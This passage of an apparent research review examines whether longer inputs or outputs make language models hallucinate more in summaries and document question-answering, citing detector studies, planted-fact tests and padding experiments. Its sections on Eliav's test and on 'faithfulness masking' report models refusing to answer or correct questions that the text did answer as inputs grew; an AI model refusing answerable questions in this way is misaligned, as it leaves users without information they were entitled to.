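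Random mistakes by readers make real differences look smaller. Suppose readers catch 80% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flag 5% of supported ones. By the formula for detectors, a true change of four points would then be measured as three. Such mistakes could hide a small length effect in the work on BART and PEGASUS, but they are unlikely to have created a false one, because the readers compared the summaries with the same documents at every limit.

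Readers sometimes disagree about what counts as support. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, took passages from FaithBench, added summaries by newer models and labelled 2,044 sentences from scratch. In one case, the source mentions the golfer Jack Nicklaus's sixth green jacket, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would accept this, but a reader who doesn't know that the winner gets a green jacket couldn't confirm it from the source. On average, about 9% of the models' sentences could be confirmed only with outside knowledge. Even for leading models such as GPT-5, around 6% were hallucinations. Long documents are often more specialised, so such disagreements may be more common in studies that compare them with short ones.

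Results also depend on whether readers judge each sentence or give the whole summary a single label. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections with one human label per summary. In theory, one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but the labels often tracked the average quality of the sentences. In one collection, five language-model judges all found an unsupported sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had passed, compared with 2% to 14% in the other three. A person rechecked a sample of the flagged sentences and confirmed 50% to 89% of them as errors, depending on the collection.

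This habit could hide a length effect, since a reader may overlook one bad sentence among thirty more easily than one among three. But the four collections don't show such a pattern, since the one with the longest summaries had the second-lowest share of suspicious labels, at 7%. The problem is smaller in the studies of BART and PEGASUS and of whole books because their readers judged sentences or claims one at a time.

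The age of the models limits how far these results apply to current ones. BART and PEGASUS were trained to summarise on a single collection of documents and could take in at most 8,000 tokens. The book summaries that Kim and colleagues studied date from February 2024. Ding and colleagues tested GPT-5, but only on short passages.

Repeating the book study with newer models would be slow and expensive. Each reader needed about 11 hours to judge the five summaries of a book and received $200, and the whole project cost $5,200. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025), a study of how to rate novels, calls human annotation at this length impractical to scale. But for about the same $5,200, the readers could have tested the effect of length instead of comparing models, by judging one model's summaries of the same 26 books at five input lengths.

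## Experiments that lengthen the source or the summary

Most of the evidence on models newer than BART and PEGASUS comes from hallucination detectors, which make it practical to lengthen the input in many small steps.

### Adding documents one at a time

Wan and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, summarise one document, then the same document together with a second, and so on. The full sets had five documents, or ten in one collection. For scientific papers, the "documents" were sections of a single paper. MiniCheck scored each summary against the documents that the model had read. The results differed between collections:

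| Collection | Average words in the full set | Faithfulness as the set grew |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-XScience (short texts from related research papers) | 805 | Fell |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 2,850 | Fell, then recovered |
| MultiNews (news articles) | 4,926 | Rose for most models |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 5,826 | Fell, then recovered |

The changes were modest. On the arXiv papers, for example, the scores stayed between roughly 90% and 98%.

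Wan and colleagues suggest that models "switch modes" at a certain input length. Below that length, a model handles the start of the input best, so each added document brings more errors. Above it, the model focuses on the documents at the end and summarises those faithfully. If they are right, faithfulness recovers because the model gives less attention to much of the input.

The threshold can't be a fixed number of words. The MultiNews articles average 985 words each, between the PubMed sections (570) and the arXiv sections (1,165), yet MultiNews showed a steady rise where the other two showed a dip. The recovery may have simpler causes. The last section of a scientific paper is usually a conclusion that restates the main findings, so adding it gives the model sentences that are easy to summarise correctly. The detector may also contribute, since an unsupported sentence is more likely to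 match something by accident in a larger set of documents.

### Position and order

The idea of a shift towards the end comes partly from a second analysis that examined which documents the models summarised faithfully. A summary with one correct sentence about each of five documents would seem only 20% faithful if checked against any one of them. Wan and colleagues therefore assigned each summary sentence to the document that supported it best, and averaged the scores for each position in the input.

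In four of the six collections, average faithfulness followed a U-shape, lower for documents in the middle than for those at either end. However, the Mixtral models were most faithful to the opening documents, especially in arXiv papers. On SummHay, where each input consists of 100 documents, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were weakest in the middle, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was strongest there. The U-shape persisted when the researchers used a different program to match sentences to documents, and when they replaced MiniCheck with GPT-4o as the judge on a smaller sample.

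Summaries of scientific papers may be weaker on the middle of the paper because methods and results are harder to summarise than introductions and conclusions. This explanation doesn't apply to MultiNews and Multi-XScience, where the source texts come in random order.

A reordering test separates position from content more directly. As in their test of GPT-4o as a judge, Wan and colleagues moved the most important documents around, this time measuring importance by similarity to the reference summary. The model, GPT-4o, read the same text each time, so the input length didn't change. Its summaries had these faithfulness scores:

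| Collection | Original order | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

For scientific papers, the order made little difference, and the middle was the best place for important material by a small margin. This suggests that the U-shape in those collections came mostly from what the middle sections contain. In the two collections with short sets in random order, the middle was the worst place, but the differences on MultiNews were small for a sample of 100.

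In SummHay, whose inputs average about 88,000 words, moving the important documents from the start to the end raised faithfulness by 21.9 points. The original random order, which scatters the important documents, gave a score close to the average of the other three orders. These results fit the idea that GPT-4o favours the end of a very long input. An experiment could therefore find a steep decline in faithfulness with length, or hardly any, depending on where it puts the important material. Because of the cost, Wan and colleagues did not add SummHay's documents one at a time, so their results can't show at what length between about 8,000 and 88,000 words the preference for the end becomes so strong.

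### Summaries of two to ten documents

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) used SummHay's documents in smaller sets. These documents are 500 news articles and 500 conversations, each about 750 words long, that GPT-4o wrote around a list of planted facts. Each fact appears in at least six documents, and because the facts were planted, the researchers knew which ones any set contained. The sets had two, three, four, five or ten documents and ranged from about 1,800 to 9,900 tokens. Five models had to list, in bullet points, all the information in a set about a particular subtopic. GPT-4o mini compared the bullets with the planted facts on that subtopic, and a bullet that matched none of them counted as hallucinated.

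By this measure, the models hallucinated in 20% to 45% of the bullets for news and 52% to 75% for conversations, depending on the model and the size of the set. Between two documents and ten, the rate changed by no more than about five points for four of the models and rose by up to ten points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The share of planted facts that the summaries covered fell much more clearly, so for most of the models the main effect of extra documents was more omissions.

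Belem and colleagues read more than 700 bullets from summaries of two-document sets and sorted the errors by type. Most of the bullets counted as "hallucinated" were too general to be informative, repeated another bullet or concerned the wrong subtopic, rather than making unsupported statements. GPT-4o made 55 errors in its ordinary news summaries. About 22% of them distorted a detail, for instance by turning one person's opinion into a general claim, and none was a fabrication. Distortions and fabrications together made up about two-fifths of the errors for Qwen 2 and a fifth for four other models. So if 30% of the bullets from one of those four models count as errors, perhaps 6% of all its bullets misstate the source or add to it.

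The flat rate is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, the researchers sorted errors by type only for sets of two documents, so the mix could change unnoticed as sets grow. If fabrications became more common while repetitions became rarer, the total could stay the same. Second, larger sets contain more planted facts about the subtopic. The average rises from 2.0 in sets of two documents to 5.9 in sets of ten for conversations, and from 5.2 to 9.2 for news. If a model lists six different points, at least four will match nothing when there are only two facts to find, but all six could match when there are six. This makes padding look worse in small sets and could hide a real increase in errors in large ones.

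In a preliminary experiment, Belem and colleagues set a limit of 300 words, which was more than the planted facts needed. All the models except GPT-3.5-Turbo padded their summaries towards the limit, writing up to 200 words more than the reference text. The excess was greatest for the smallest sets. Replacing the limit with a request to be "concise and clear" shortened the summaries by 50 to 150 words. The researchers suspect that padding leads to hallucination but did not measure this. If they are right, a fixed word limit causes the most hallucination when the source is short, which would make short sources look more prone to hallucination than they are. Padding could also help explain the invented details that Bao and colleagues found in summaries of very short passages.

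Bullets further down the list were less likely to be correct, whatever the number of documents. The exception was the first three positions, where accuracy rose because summaries often opened with a broad remark that matched no planted fact. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to end with one or two general lessons, so part of the decline comes from how the scoring treats conclusions. The researchers could trace a wrong bullet to its source when it shared a 50-character string with a document. In three of the five models, these traceable bullets came slightly more often from the last documents in the input.

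When Belem and colleagues asked only for facts that appeared in at least two documents, the models wrote shorter lists, but the hallucination rate rose by about ten points for news and four for conversations. The rate rose because the models often listed facts that appeared in only one document, which broke the instruction but did not misrepresent the source.

In the most worrying test of longer inputs, Belem and colleagues paired 250 sets of documents with a subtopic that was related to the general theme but absent from the text. They told the models to write "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so only 21% of the time on conversations. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result, 71% on news. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway in up to 44% of cases. Correct refusals became much rarer as the number of documents grew, especially for conversations, although Llama's rate fell by less than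 8%.

This looks like an effect of input length, since the right answer was the same three words at every length. It may not be an effect on hallucination, because the test recorded only whether a model wrote a summary, not what the summary said. Ten documents contain more material close to the missing subtopic than two do, so a model can include more facts that are true but irrelevant. A summary of those facts would break the instructions, but nothing in it would be invented.

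### Short and long summaries

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* tests four small models, controlling both input length and output length to separate their effects. Versions of the paper differ in their input ranges and results, and the figures here come from the third and latest version. The models summarised Wikipedia texts of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, in steps of 1,000. They wrote a short summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one of up to 30% of the source's length. The target for the long summary was 200 to 250 words for 1,000-token texts and 1,600 to 2,000 words for 8,000-token texts.

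GPT-4 judged the long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B and found no decline:

| Source length (tokens) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (%) | 83.3 | 86.7 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 86.8 |

The average was 83.0% for the four shorter lengths and 85.8% for the four longer ones. However, the summaries did not grow as much as instructed. For sources of 7,000 tokens, Llama's long summaries averaged 834 words, about half the requested length. With long sources, the models also often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, and the researchers excluded those summaries. If the excluded summaries contained more hallucinations than the rest, including them would lower the scores for long sources.

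For a closer look, the researchers divided each summary into five equal parts and had a detector score the atomic facts in each part. The next table averages their scores over the five parts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The "final drop" is how far the last part falls below the average of the first four, averaged over all eight source lengths. (The main text of the paper prints one set of scores under Llama's name that the appendix assigns to GPT-4o mini. The table follows the appendix.)

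| Model | Short summaries, 1,000 → 8,000 tokens | Long summaries, 1,000 → 8,000 tokens | Final drop, short | Final drop, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 → 73 | 71 → 74 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 → 80 | 76 → 77 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72 → 76 | 72 → 70 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 78 → 82 | 81 → 85 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The column for short summaries comes closest to isolating the effect of input length, because the requested summary length stays the same while the source grows. No model scored lower at 8,000 tokens than at 1,000, and three scored four to six points higher. The detector may have scored summaries of longer sources too high, since a longer source offers more chances of an accidental match. But evaluation with GPT-4, which used a different method, also showed no decline.

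In GPT-4o mini's results, an effect of output length could be mistaken for an effect of input length. With 1,000-token sources, its long summaries are not much longer than its short ones and score almost the same. With 8,000-token sources, the long summaries score more than six points lower than the short ones. A test of only the long summaries would have suggested that longer sources make this model slightly less faithful, but its short summaries scored higher when the sources were longer. The other models don't fit this pattern as well. For the longest sources, Qwen's long summaries scored three points below its short ones, but Llama's and Mistral's long summaries scored higher than their short ones.

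The paper's main claim is that hallucinations are concentrated at the end of a summary, and the last two columns support this in every case except Mistral's long summaries. The paper describes the drop as more severe in long summaries, which is true of Llama and Qwen, by about two points, but not of the other two models. The drop also appeared in Llama's summaries of arXiv papers, PubMed papers and government reports, averaging 6.0, 8.2 and 5.4 points respectively in the long summaries.

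The drop at the end of a summary may also depend on the length of the source. In the short summaries, Llama's drop averaged 4.7 points for sources of up to 4,000 tokens and 8.4 points for longer ones. GPT-4o mini's rose from 7.9 to 11.5, while Qwen's and Mistral's changed by less than a point. The paper concludes that source length has no significant effect on the drop, and the figures do vary a lot from one length to the next. Still, a longer source could make the ends of some models' summaries worse without lowering their overall scores.

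### Why the end of a summary might be less faithful

One possible explanation is that summaries naturally begin with clear, central facts and end with vaguer material. To test this, the researchers compared Llama's summaries of news articles with human-written ones. Llama's scores fell below 60 at the end. Scores for the human summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered, so a weak ending is not inevitable.

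However, the comparison doesn't rule out a problem with the detector. Mujahid and colleagues found that most detectors gave lower scores to broad claims in legal texts and stories, and models often end with a broad claim. If the human writers ended with a specific fact and Llama with a general lesson, the detector could create some of the difference between them.

The researchers also measured attention in Llama and Mistral. They divided the source and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and calculated the average attention weights between these blocks and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. In Llama, the weights for the last sentence were nearly four times as high as for the other two, while in Mistral all three were similar. The researchers conclude that Llama relies more and more on its own earlier text as it writes, and that this leads to hallucination. But the evidence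 is a correlation across two models. The last sentence also has more summary text before it than the first does, so we should expect some shift even in a faithful summary. And Mistral's short summaries also get worse towards the end, which similar attention weights across the three sentences would not explain.

The same problem occurs when there is no source. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o to write about people and other subjects from prior knowledge, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker looked up each atomic fact on Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google. In 183 biographies, the share of facts it could confirm fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of facts. Longer texts probably contain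 more obscure facts, which are harder to confirm, so part of the decline may come from false alarms.

Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations on the biographies. The first was that early errors cause later ones, as in the snowball effect that Huang and colleagues describe. An unsupported fact made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect did not last. The researchers also planted an error in the opening sentence of each biography, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The rest of the biography was 91.2% accurate after a false opening and 90.8% after the original one.

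The second explanation was that errors increase as the text grows because the model has to take more of it into account. In a test of this, GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life, followed by 200 words on the person's career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words lowered the accuracy of the second only from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the first section was about personal life instead, the accuracy of the career section rose slightly. This is evidence against the explanation, at least for a model working from prior knowledge and for a few hundred words of text.

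The third explanation, which Zhao and colleagues call "facts exhaustion", had more support. A model may start with the facts it can produce most reliably and turn to less certain ones as it writes more. To test this, they compared 400-word texts on one topic with 400-word texts divided equally between two. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% when each topic had its own text and 88.3% when they shared one. The other pairs of topics gave similar results, with gains of up to 2.9 points. The total length was the same, so the gains came from writing less about each topic.

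A summariser can run out of facts too, if the source is short and the instructions ask for a lot of text. This fits the padding that Belem and colleagues saw with the 300-word limit. It doesn't explain why Llama's short summaries of 8,000-token sources had a final drop of almost 13 points, since a model that has written 150 words about a text of that length still has plenty of material left. (In image description, where hallucinations also become more frequent later in a response, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, blame not length itself but the model's reliance on context, including its own earlier text, to stay coherent and seem complete.)

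### How much of the input effect could be an output effect

How much output length can explain depends on whether a study counts errors per summary or per statement. In the biographies, the share of unconfirmed facts rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500 words. If a text five times as long contains five times as many facts, it has roughly 8.6 times as many errors. A factor of 5 comes from the number of facts and only 1.7 from the higher error rate. Output length could therefore account for most of a large difference in errors per summary between, say, news articles and government reports.

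Output length explains less when errors are counted per statement. With longer outputs, scores fell by four points in the biographies and by more than six in GPT-4o mini's summaries of 8,000-token sources, while Mistral's did not fall. But source length also had no general effect up to 8,000 tokens. Average scores for short summaries stayed the same or rose as the sources grew, and four of the five models that Belem and colleagues tested had nearly constant error rates for inputs of up to about 10,000 tokens.

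Differences in length can also distort comparisons of writing styles. In a question-answering experiment in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), concise answers were no more faithful to the retrieved passages than wordy ones when the researchers controlled for length, using 50 answers in each style. Without that control, the concise answers had seemed more faithful.

Output length probably doesn't explain two of the other results. Reordering SummHay changed GPT-4o's faithfulness by almost 22 points even though the input contained the same text, and the models summarised an absent subtopic more often when they had more documents to read. Both results suggest that models have trouble with long inputs, though the first depends on where material appears in the input and the second may not involve invented content.

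A result with newer models also suggests that longer sources may be harder to summarize faithfully. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On SciNews, a collection of scientific papers with summaries for general readers, the human summaries scored higher for faithfulness, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.57 points for the longest third. Both summaries in each comparison cover the same paper, so a paper that is hard to judge should affect both scores similarly. But the models' summaries were also longer, relative to the source, than the human ones. If that difference grows with paper length, output length could account for part of the widening gap.

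## Question tests with answers known in advance

Tests with answers known in advance avoid the problems of detectors. Researchers plant facts in a long text, ask a model about them and compare its replies with an answer key. They can also ask about something that isn't in the text, and the model should then reply that the text doesn't contain the answer. A model's fabrication rate is the share of these unanswerable questions that it answers with a made-up fact.

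Early tests of long inputs mostly used questions whose answers were in the text. The best known is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. In this test, the model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. A model can pass and still invent answers to questions that the text doesn't answer.

### Questions about things that are not in the documents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured fabrication in 35 models, using 172 billion tokens. A program fills a database with fictional entities and facts about them, then uses templates to turn the records into documents. For example, if the database describes 300 employees and none is called Marta Quill, a question about her start date has no true answer. Any date a model gives is therefore wrong, and a program can mark the reply without a detector.

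Other trap questions ask for a detail that one document lacks but others of its type sometimes include. A model may copy the detail from another record. The source supports neither a copied detail nor an invented date, but copying involves confusing similar records. The published fabrication rates combine both kinds of question, so they don't show how often each error happened.

All 35 models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download them. Roig tested all of them with inputs of 32,000 tokens, 26 with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000, leaving out models that could not accept the longer inputs. Each model ran at four temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. These are the results for nine of the models, at whichever temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate:

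| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | – |
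| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | – |

The lowest rate of any model was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. These figures exaggerate the rise because GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at the first two lengths, was not tested at 200,000. Among the 11 models tested at every length, the lowest rate rose only from 7.04% to 7.99% and then 10.25%.

Comparing each model with itself is more informative. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven, with a median change of +3.8 percentage points. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, it rose for all 11 models, by a median of 9.6 points. Some of the smaller changes are noise, since the same model gave rates of 21.6% and 24.0% on two servers of the same type. If we ignore changes smaller than that 2.4-point difference, 14 models got worse between 32,000 and 128,000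 tokens and five got better.

The effect of input length varies widely between models. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next both fabricated answers to 7% of the trap questions at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 tokens GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to about 70% and Qwen3 Next to 10%. A model that does well at one length may also do badly at a longer one. GLM 4.7 improved between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then fabricated answers to nearly half of the trap questions at 200,000.

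Roig points out that three of the models whose fabrication rates fell at 128,000 tokens (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Granite 4.0 H Small) perform poorly in general. Llama 3.2 1B had the largest fall, from 47% to 28%, but even at 32,000 tokens it answered only 15% of the simple questions about facts that were present. A model that weak may fabricate less because it gives fewer usable answers. This doesn't explain the improvement in GLM 4.7, which answered 95% of those questions correctly. The other three falls were in Granite 4.0 H Micro and two Qwen3 models, and the Qwen3 falls were small enough to be noise.

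The test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the longer inputs also contained more entities that a model could mistake for the missing one.

Models that were good at finding facts were not necessarily good at avoiding fabrication. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 91% and 90% of simple questions about facts in the documents, but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3% of the trap questions and Llama 3.1 70B to 50%. Model size doesn't explain such differences, since the fabrication rate for Llama 3.1 was 40% with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. Roig suggests that resistance to fabrication comes from training. This fits the similarities within model families, but the study did not compare training methods.

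Long inputs also made some models repeat themselves endlessly. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token, Llama 3.1 8B got stuck repeating itself in 14% of its replies at 128,000 tokens. At temperature 1.0 it did so in 2%, probably because the added randomness helps a model break out of a loop. Temperature zero, which people often recommend for factual work, gave the lowest fabrication rate in only 47% of the 90 combinations of model, length and hardware.

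Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and developed the test method there. Roig acknowledges that nobody has replicated the findings with a different method, that the study covers no closed models such as GPT or Claude, and that fabrication rates may differ for summarisation.

### A test that found no invented answers

Four months later, Eliav (2026) reported in *Prompt Design at Scale* a fabrication rate of zero at every length tested. The source text was the Book of Veyra, a computer-generated reference work about 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read extracts of up to 512,000 tokens, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models read up to 128,000.

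Some questions asked for a fact that the book states, such as the name of a star. Others contained a false claim, for example that the star of the Flasb system is 500,000 kilometres wide, when the book gives 412,000. The rest asked for a fact about an entity that the book never states. None of the models' 5,760 answers to these last questions was invented. The models agreed with the false claims at most 8.3% of the time in any combination of model, length and format.

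As the input grew, the models instead became more likely to refuse to answer. The table shows how often they refused when a question contained a false claim, even though the book held the information needed to correct it:

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70% | 90% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 32% | 22% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 4% | 25% |
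| Qwen 27B | 1% | 13% | 36% | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 9% | 15% | – |

Refusals can't explain the whole result, although Eliav points out that a model that refused every question would also have a fabrication rate of zero. At 2,000 tokens, most of the models almost never refused to correct a false claim, and they still fabricated nothing. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku refused 90% of the questions with false claims but correctly answered more than 80% of the ordinary ones in three of the four text formats.

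The 5,760 answers came from only about 120 different absent-fact questions, 20 for each of six lengths. Eliav asked the models each question three times in every format. The result is therefore less certain than one from 5,760 different questions, but it is still very different from Roig's.

The traps may have been easier to spot in the Book of Veyra, where every entry of a given type has the same attributes, so a missing fact is probably one that no similar entry contains either. In Roig's documents, only some records contain the optional details, so a model can copy a missing detail from another record. Eliav's models are also mostly closed and newer, and training may have taught them to refuse when unsure. Eliav suggests the training explanation but did not test it. Doing so would require comparing a model before and after that training.

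Eliav also presented the same facts as plain lines, prose, tables and markdown (a simple markup for headings and bold text). Up to 64,000 tokens, the models answered almost every ordinary question correctly in all four formats. At 128,000, Claude Haiku got 38% right with plain lines and 82% to 87% with the other formats. But at 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet did best with plain lines, getting 87% right, compared with 67% for both prose and markdown. About three-quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers with markdown were refusals.

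The formats also differ in length. The largest extract took about 374,000 tokens as plain lines, 457,000 as prose and 512,000 as tables. Sonnet did best with plain lines, the shortest format, but length can't be the whole explanation, because it also did better with tables than with prose. Layout may make one source harder to use than another of the same length.

Another problem with comparing lengths is that each length had its own questions, and some questions are easier than others. Eliav therefore also asked the same 20 questions at every length. Gemini's accuracy with markdown rose from 90% to 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens on the questions that differed by length, but it did not improve on the fixed set.

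### Telling models not to make things up

Instructions can also reduce fabrication, but they may make a model overlook facts that are in the text. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted a paragraph of made-up facts at ten different depths in Honoré de Balzac's novels and asked four models 30 questions about each version. The text filled between 10% and 100% of each model's context window. The researchers made the shorter versions by condensing passages of the novels, so those versions were also denser.

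The standard instructions told the model to infer the most logical answer, without adding assumptions, if the story did not state one. The stricter version also told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was missing, and ended with "Don't make it up." GPT-5-mini marked the replies, and its marks matched a person's in 59 of 60 cases.

The paper gives a "faithfulness" score that measures whether models avoid inventing answers. The table subtracts this score from 100% to give a fabrication rate:

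| Model and maximum input | Instructions | Stated facts found, all lengths | Stated facts found, maximum | Fabrication, all lengths | Fabrication, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1 million tokens | Standard | 98.4% | 99.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| | Strict | 98.0% | 97.0% | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, 272,000 | Standard | 96.4% | 89.0% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| | Strict | 90.3% | 72.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
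| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 175,000 | Standard | 78.7% | 68.0% | 16.8% | 22.0% |
| | Strict | 78.8% | 67.0% | 17.6% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 128,000 | Standard | 99.4% | 99.0% | 13.3% | 16.0% |
| | Strict | 98.7% | 97.0% | 8.8% | 13.1% |

The strict instructions substantially changed only ChatGPT-5-mini's results. At its maximum input, they lowered its fabrication rate by 17 points, but they also lowered the share of stated facts it found by 17 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many questions have no answer in the text and whether a fabrication does more harm than a missing fact. DeepSeek had a better trade-off, because averaged over all lengths, its fabrication rate fell by 4.5 points and the share of stated facts it found fell by less than one point. The strict instructions made almost no difference to Gemini or Claude.

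Some of ChatGPT's improvement came from refusing to answer. It fabricated less at the lengths and depths where it most often failed to report facts that were in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking". Summaries could have the same problem, since a nearly empty summary contains few hallucinations but is of little use.

Under the standard instructions, input length affected missed facts more than fabrications. At maximum input, the share of stated facts found was 7 percentage points below the average over all lengths for ChatGPT and 11 points below for Claude. Fabrication rates were above average by 0.5 points (Gemini) to 5 points (Claude). Each figure for maximum input is based on about 100 answers, so even Claude's 5-point increase in fabrications could be due to chance.

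A second test kept the input at its maximum length and placed ten facts in the text in nine patterns. Under the standard instructions, ChatGPT found all ten facts when most were near the beginning or end, and none when they clustered in the middle. The paper gives odds of about 1 in 93,000 that chance would produce so large a difference. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but the model answered all 30 questions in a single reply, and each pattern was tested only once with each set of instructions, so one bad reply could account for all ten failures.

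### Adding only padding

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* separates the effect of length from that of extra documents by padding short problems with text that is useless for the task. The researchers put the evidence at the start, the question at the end, and the padding in between. The padding was unrelated essays in the first experiment and blank spaces in the second.

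They also asked the models to recite the evidence and question word for word, to check that the models could still find both. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, about as many as when the problems stood alone. But its accuracy in solving them dropped by 24.2%.

In one problem, *x*₁ is 100, *x*₂ equals *x*₁, and *x*₃ is *x*₂ plus 46. Without padding, the model correctly answered 146. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, it worked out that *x*₂ is 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of *x*₂ and couldn't solve the problem. In a summary, such a statement would be a contradiction, even though the model had already found the right fact.

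In the third experiment, the researchers masked the padding, which means that the model's attention mechanism could not use it at all. The model could see only the words of the original short problem, but the question's position was thousands of tokens later. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
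| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Distraction can't explain these losses because the models could not see the padding. The researchers think the losses arise because training biases models towards certain positions. Accuracy also fell, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, when the researchers put the blank spaces before the evidence and the question directly after it, so the distance between evidence and question can't be the only cause.

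These are small models, and some larger closed ones did much better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every addition problem right. GPT-4o lost one point on the multiple-choice questions and seven on school mathematics, while Gemini gained six on mathematics. But Claude's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude probably often failed to choose an option.

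This is strong evidence that length alone can make some models worse at reasoning, but not that it makes them invent more. The result matters most for summary statements that the model has to work out, such as a total or a trend, and least for those that repeat a fact from the source.

### "Context rot" and newer models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. The company popularised the phrase "context rot" for this decline. According to Eliav, the inputs ranged from 10,000 to 500,000 tokens. ZenML's summary of the report, also titled *Context Rot*, describes tasks such as finding a fact and copying out text, and reports that the results also depended on distracting passages and on how closely the question resembled the fact to be found. Miscopying text is closer to a summary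 error than failing a calculation is, but "context rot" covers all of these problems and doesn't distinguish inventions from omissions.

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, found almost no decline. At the start of a conversation, they gave each model 12 facts to remember, such as a project's codename. In every later turn, the user sent 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or misleading text, and the model had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 facts right when its test stopped after 142 turns, and a DeepSeek model had them right after 200. When the user tried to change the codename, GPT-4o pointed out the original one and asked which was correct.

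This was an easy test of memory because GPT-4o often repeated the facts in its summaries, so it could copy them from its last reply instead of finding them at the start of a long conversation. The same may be true of DeepSeek. Two hundred messages of that size contain between 80,000 and 160,000 words, which may have exceeded DeepSeek's context window, though Ma and Liu assumed that the conversation would fit. They also had a language model grade the replies for coherence and correctness, and measured how far the summaries drifted from an early one, but they did not count invented statements.

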